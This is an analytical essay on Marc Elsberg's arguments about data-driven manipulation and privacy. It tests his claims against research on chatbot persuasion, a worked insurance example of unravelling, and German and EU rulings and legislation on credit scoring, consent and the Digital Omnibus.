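Elsberg assumes that whoever steers people's ideas and wishes thereby steers their actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that link. In its first experiment, people who talked to a persuasive chatbot were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition than people who had chatted about something neutral, but the effects on opinions and on signatures were uncorrelated. A chatbot might therefore get people to act without first changing what they think, which is, if anything, more worrying than what Elsberg describes. The paper cautions that it may be hard to get people to engage like this outside a paid survey.

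These chatbots argued for a political position in a conversation where participants could disagree, whereas Elsberg's Freemee gives advice that its users have asked for, over months, on matters where they trust it, and hides whose interests the advice serves. An experiment testing that kind of influence would be unethical without consent and difficult with it, so the third claim remains largely untested. Getting someone to give a signature, a single act that takes little effort, is also far from controlling how they live.

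The role of personal data is uncertain too. Elsberg thinks companies can steer us because they know us so well, yet the Facebook emotion experiment removed posts at random, and Epstein and Robertson could bias a ranking without a profile of each voter. In the British chatbot research, tailoring arguments to the individual increased persuasion less than changing the model's training and instructions did. The voting message comes closest to supporting Elsberg, because it worked only when Facebook used what it knew about people's friends. Much of the power in these experiments came from controlling what people see, and a company could keep much of that power even if it knew far less about them.

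In his essay on "Zero", Meyer-Ebrecht worries about advice even when nobody has tampered with it. His hypothesis is that people learn to decide by deciding. He compares this to climbing stairs, which we can still do but do reluctantly once somebody offers us a lift. He taught his children that they could cross an empty road at a red light if they looked, judged the risk and took responsibility for it. If he is right, honest companies could make people reluctant to decide for themselves as easily as dishonest ones could.

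## Why can users not simply opt out, and what protection did he call for?

Elsberg thinks users' freedom to delete an app whose advice they distrust is mostly theoretical. He grants in the lecture that users now often formally consent to the trade in their data, but most have not read the terms, let alone understood them. They also don't realise what their data are worth, because nobody states the price. Anyone who wants the service has to give their data in exchange. Near-monopolists often dominate these markets, so people who refuse have no comparable alternative and are at a clear disadvantage.

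Clearer terms would not solve this. Suppose a football club announces its children's training times only in a WhatsApp group. A mother can read the terms, dislike them and still have to join, unless she wants to ring another parent every week. The other parents keep her there as much as the company does, and a rival app with better privacy is useless to her until the whole team moves. Switching search engines takes a minute because nobody else has to switch too. Marc-Uwe Kling, author of the comic bestseller "Die Känguru-Chroniken", helps people stop using the big tech companies' services. In an interview with Gupta (2026), *Marc-Uwe Kling über Digitalkonzerne*, he says that fortunately there are alternatives everywhere. That is true of search and email, but less true of group chats like the football club's.

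### The mineral-water effect

Elsberg thinks even complete withdrawal would not work. When most people are as transparent as drops of water, he says, those who withdraw stand out all the more, like air bubbles. He calls this the mineral-water effect. Companies can still assess and trade people who stay out of the market, though they are worth less.

An invented example shows how withholding data can reveal something about a person. An insurer has 1,000 customers, half healthy and half unhealthy, and offers a discount to those who share data from a fitness tracker. Eighty per cent of the healthy customers accept, as do 20 per cent of the unhealthy ones. A healthy customer costs the insurer €1,000 a year and an unhealthy one €3,000.

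| | Share their data | Share nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy customers | 400 | 100 |
| Unhealthy customers | 100 | 400 |
| Proportion who are unhealthy | 20% | 80% |
| Average cost per customer | €1,400 | €2,600 |

The insurer has no data about the people who declined, but it will be right four times out of five if it assumes they are unhealthy. Before the offer, everyone paid €2,000. If premiums now follow the average cost of each group, the 100 healthy people who wanted to keep their privacy pay €2,600, which is €1,600 more than they cost. Many of them will give in and share their data. Each one who does leaves the remaining group less healthy on average, so its premium climbs towards €3,000, a process economists call unravelling.

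Elsberg's image of the bubbles is slightly misleading, because the effect depends on who stays silent, not on how few do. In the example, half of all customers share nothing, so they hardly stand out, but the insurer still learns something from their refusal. If 80 per cent of each group had shared, the silent customers would be rare, but half of them would be healthy and the insurer would learn nothing from their refusal. The effect therefore requires a reward that attracts some people more than others, such as a discount for good data. Lawmakers can limit it. In Germany, contributions to statutory health insurance depend on income, not health, although insurers may pay bonuses for healthy behaviour.

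Another reason Elsberg does not consider refusing these technologies a sensible option is that they do so much good. He asks instead how society can keep power in balance.

### Tor, Startpage and a phone left at home

In the interview with Deutsche Telekom, Elsberg says that anyone who wants to take part in everyday life and still protect their data needs specialist knowledge and has to make a considerable effort. He includes himself in this. He nevertheless suggests a few things that people can do:

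- browse with Tor, which sends traffic through several computers so that no single one knows both who the user is and which site they are visiting
- search with Startpage, which passes queries on to a larger search engine without the user's identity
- use loyalty and discount cards less, or not at all
- leave the mobile phone at home from time to time.

He calls these "small symbolic steps" that at least send a signal to companies and authorities. In the lecture, he says that giving up Facebook, mobile phones and loyalty cards doesn't help. The two statements are compatible if he means that such steps don't protect the person who takes them but may still have a political effect.

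The insurance example suggests that they could do more than that. If only 60 per cent of the healthy customers shared their data, the silent group would contain 200 healthy and 400 unhealthy people, and the insurer's guess would be wrong one time in three instead of one in five. Healthy people who keep quiet would therefore give the unhealthy some cover, at their own expense. This would take many people willing to pay, and Elsberg doesn't ask for this kind of solidarity.

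His suggestions also differ in how visible they make the user. A website can usually recognise a visitor who comes through Tor, so Tor users really are bubbles in the water. Searching with Startpage leaves no obvious gap, so it offers practical protection, though only for searches.

### Void contracts and unsaleable votes

Since individuals can do so little, Elsberg turns to the law. He observes that a contract can often be declared void if the parties are very unequal, which protects the weaker side afterwards, but adds that such relationships should ideally never arise. He asks whether we simply need to apply the "existing (and planned)" laws that forbid turning human beings into goods. He also suggests that perhaps people must not sell their data, for the same reason that they must not sell their vote.

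Elsberg's remark about contracts makes the law sound more helpful than it is. A German court can treat a contract as void if one party has exploited the other's predicament or inexperience to get something clearly out of proportion to what it gave. Inequality alone isn't enough. A Facebook user would have to show that her data were worth far more than the service, which is difficult because, as Elsberg says, nobody states the price. If she won, she would probably lose her account, and the company would keep what it had already learnt from millions of similar users.

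He doesn't name any of the laws against turning people into goods. The planned law may be the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union was still negotiating when he gave both talks. But the GDPR regulates how companies use data and does not prohibit trading it.

The comparison with votes is the most promising of the three. Elsberg gives two possible answers to people who ask why they shouldn't sell data that belongs to them. One is that they may, just as they may sell their labour. The other is that data is like a vote, which people may not sell because the buyer would gain power over everyone else as well. Elsberg doesn't link this to the mineral-water effect, but the link would strengthen his case. In the insurance example, customers who accept the discount raise the premium for those who disclose nothing, so selling data, like selling a vote, can harm people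 who never agreed to the sale. The comparison is limited because people have to hand over data to get a diagnosis or a mortgage, but never need to hand over a vote. A ban would need to separate these cases from the sale of data for profit, and settle whether a shopper may still swap a record of her purchases for 1 per cent off.

Elsberg asks questions much more often than he makes demands, and he drafts no statute, names no authority and proposes no penalties. His one firm conclusion is that if we want to go on living in democracies, privacy has to survive as part of what makes people citizens. This lack of detail is reasonable in a novelist's lecture, but it leaves unclear exactly which business practices he would outlaw.

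### Why not let people sell their own data?

Elsberg rejects one popular remedy, data sovereignty, because it means that "we can now sell ourselves". He also calls this informational self-determination, which confuses two different ideas. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court established informational self-determination in a 1983 case about the national census, as a right to decide on the disclosure and use of one's data. The court expressly denied that people have absolute control over "their" data, so the principle is not a form of ownership. Elsberg's objection to selling data therefore doesn't apply to the right to refuse to disclose it.

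The economist Jentzsch (2018) raises the same doubt in *Dateneigentum* (Data Ownership). If the law encourages people's financial interest in disclosing data, more and more of them may publish information about themselves to get a good deal, and this could become a social compulsion that damages everyone's privacy. One of her examples is telematics, in which drivers let their insurer record how they drive. This is the same mineral-water effect, even though each person agrees to sell their data.

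Some people defend data ownership as a way to stop the trade in personal data. In a conversation published by the state data protection authority LfDI Baden-Württemberg (2021), the social psychologist Harald Welzer imagines data as property that belongs only to the person they come from. Very many business models would then become impossible, he says, but he immediately wonders whether the data would have a price and what he would get for them. Elsberg's worry starts with that possibility, because owners could also choose to sell their data, and the insurer's discount gives them a reason to.

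### The Schufa rulings

The law has changed most where Elsberg's complaint was most specific. In January 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on the case of a woman whose car loan had at first fallen through because of incorrect information from Schufa. She wanted to know how Schufa had calculated her score. The court held that she could find out which of her data Schufa had stored and used, but not how it had weighted them or which groups it had compared her with. Elsberg's complaint that we may know nothing in return therefore goes too far.

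The GDPR has since given people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. There are exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract, but even then the person can usually demand that a human look at the case. People can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Schufa argued that these rules did not apply to it because it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. But the bank usually couldn't explain the number.

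The EU's Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023 by ruling that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The court went further in February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit bureau. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she had a right to an intelligible explanation of how the bureau had used her data. Giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might help. If the bureau claims a trade secret, it has to show the information to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the bureau's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

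Customers today have a much better chance of getting an explanation than the woman in the 2014 case did, though they still have no general right to the formula. This is progress on Elsberg's broader complaint about unequal knowledge, at least for people willing to go to court.

### Consent, and what Meta charged for refusing it

The GDPR's rules on consent match Elsberg's account of dependence well. Consent has to be freely given, specific and informed, and people must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. When judging whether it was freely given, a court has to consider whether the company made the service conditional on data that the service doesn't need. The regulation's preamble adds that consent should not count where there is a clear imbalance between the parties, which is close to his point about unequal contracts. But consent is only one of six legal grounds for using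 personal data, and a company that can rely on another ground doesn't need consent.

Meta's case shows how hard it is to make refusal a real option. In July 2023 the Court of Justice said that Facebook's users must be able to refuse unnecessary data use without giving up the service, if necessary for an appropriate fee. That November, Meta offered users in the EU a choice between agreeing to personalised advertising and paying for a version without advertisements, initially €9.99 a month on the web. Elsberg had complained that nobody states the price of data. Meta's fee set a price for withholding them from personalised advertising, about €120 a year. If only the better-off can afford that, privacy becomes a privilege again, as it was in Elsberg's account of the history of bedrooms.

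The Digital Markets Act, an EU law for the largest platforms, requires that users who don't consent get an equivalent but less personalised service, as SCL's *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act* explains. The European Commission found in April 2025 that Meta's paid version did not meet this requirement and fined the company €200 million, according to Digital Policy Alert. By then Meta had added a free option with less personalised advertising. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, objects that this option appeared late in the sequence of screens, behind unclear and non-neutral wording, and says Meta made only minor changes under threat of further penalties. The Commission announced in *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) that Meta would give users a new choice in January 2026 between sharing all their data and sharing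 less.

This took more than two years for one company and one kind of choice, which supports Elsberg's preference for preventing unequal deals over repairing them afterwards. A court may yet consider the price of data. Law360's *Meta Fails To Cut Novel Damages From Facebook Data Claim* reports that Meta has lost an appeal against letting millions of Facebook users seek "user damages", a payment for the use of their data, in a competition claim.

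### Could the EU weaken these rights again?

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes meant to simplify the GDPR and other laws. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (More AI Training, Less Data Protection) that Parliament is expected to settle its own in February 2027, and negotiations between the institutions can then begin. None of these changes to the GDPR is law yet.

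Some of the Commission's proposals concern the rights that addressed Elsberg's complaint about Schufa. The Commission wants to let companies make automated decisions when a contract requires it, even if a human could have made the same decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, describes this as a shift from a prohibition with exceptions to a permission with conditions. Companies could also more easily refuse people who request their own data for purposes other than data protection.

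*Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports on a study for the European Trade Union Institute that applied the proposal to four past cases. In one, six Uber drivers had asked for their data to find out how the platform matched, priced and rated them. In 2023, an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to disclose specified data and meaningful information about certain automated systems. Under the proposal, Uber could have replied that the drivers only wanted evidence for an employment dispute. The institute is on the trade union side, but its objection is sound because people seldom ask how a score works purely out of interest in data protection.

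The member states have resisted the Commission on other points. The Commission had proposed narrowing the definition of personal data, so that information might not count as personal for a company that could not itself identify the individual. EDRi warned that this would neglect identification by inference and by linking data sets, which is how the mineral-water effect works when a company applies it to a particular person. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states kept the existing definition. They also rejected the one proposal that civil society groups had welcomed, which would have required websites to respect a single setting, for instance in the browser, instead of showing everyone a cookie banner. That might have been the most useful change in the package for users who click through terms they never read.

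The most disputed clause would let companies train AI on personal data without consent if they have a "legitimate interest", although people could object. In *AI*, the privacy group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, calls this "digital expropriation" and points out that it would cover even people who were never customers. Opting out of a service would not protect them, which is also Elsberg's point about the non-participant.

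### Collective data or smaller companies?

Daum thinks that calling this "expropriation" is a mistake because it treats data as property. He writes that the left also used to shout "My data belong to me!" and so fell for the idea of isolated individuals who each own their data. He traces the right to privacy to the rising middle class of pre-industrial England and the saying "My home is my castle". In his new book, "Lob der Überwachung" (In Praise of Surveillance), he argues for a collective data policy instead. The insurance example partly supports him, because what one customer discloses affects the others, and 1,000 owners deciding separately produce a result that many of them dislike. But Elsberg values privacy because people need somewhere to form their own views, which has little to do with property. A collective can put pressure on its members too, and anyone who praises surveillance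 has to explain how members could escape that pressure.

The media scholar Martin Andree would reduce the companies' size rather than regulate privacy. epd medien's *Medienwissenschaftler Andree* (2026) reports that at a debate in Frankfurt on 1 December 2026 he demanded a 30 per cent cap on any platform's market share. He also wants open standards, links from every platform to content elsewhere, and liability for platforms that make money from illegal content. He complained that everyone is becoming a puppet of the platforms' logic, which is almost the same image as Elsberg's puppets on chains of algorithms. His demands resemble those of the activists in "Zero" more than anything in the lecture. The media lawyer Georgios Gounalakis replied that liability would destroy the platforms' business model, and proposed a ban on addictive design instead.

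Andree's programme addresses the near-monopolies in Elsberg's account of dependence. The cap alone would do little for the mother at the football club, who would still need whichever of four or more apps the team had chosen. Open standards would help her more, because she could read the team's messages from an app she trusts. The Digital Markets Act already requires WhatsApp to work with rival messengers that request it. Neither measure would stop the mineral-water effect, because ten small insurers can offer the same discount as one large one, and each can draw the same conclusion about customers who refuse it.
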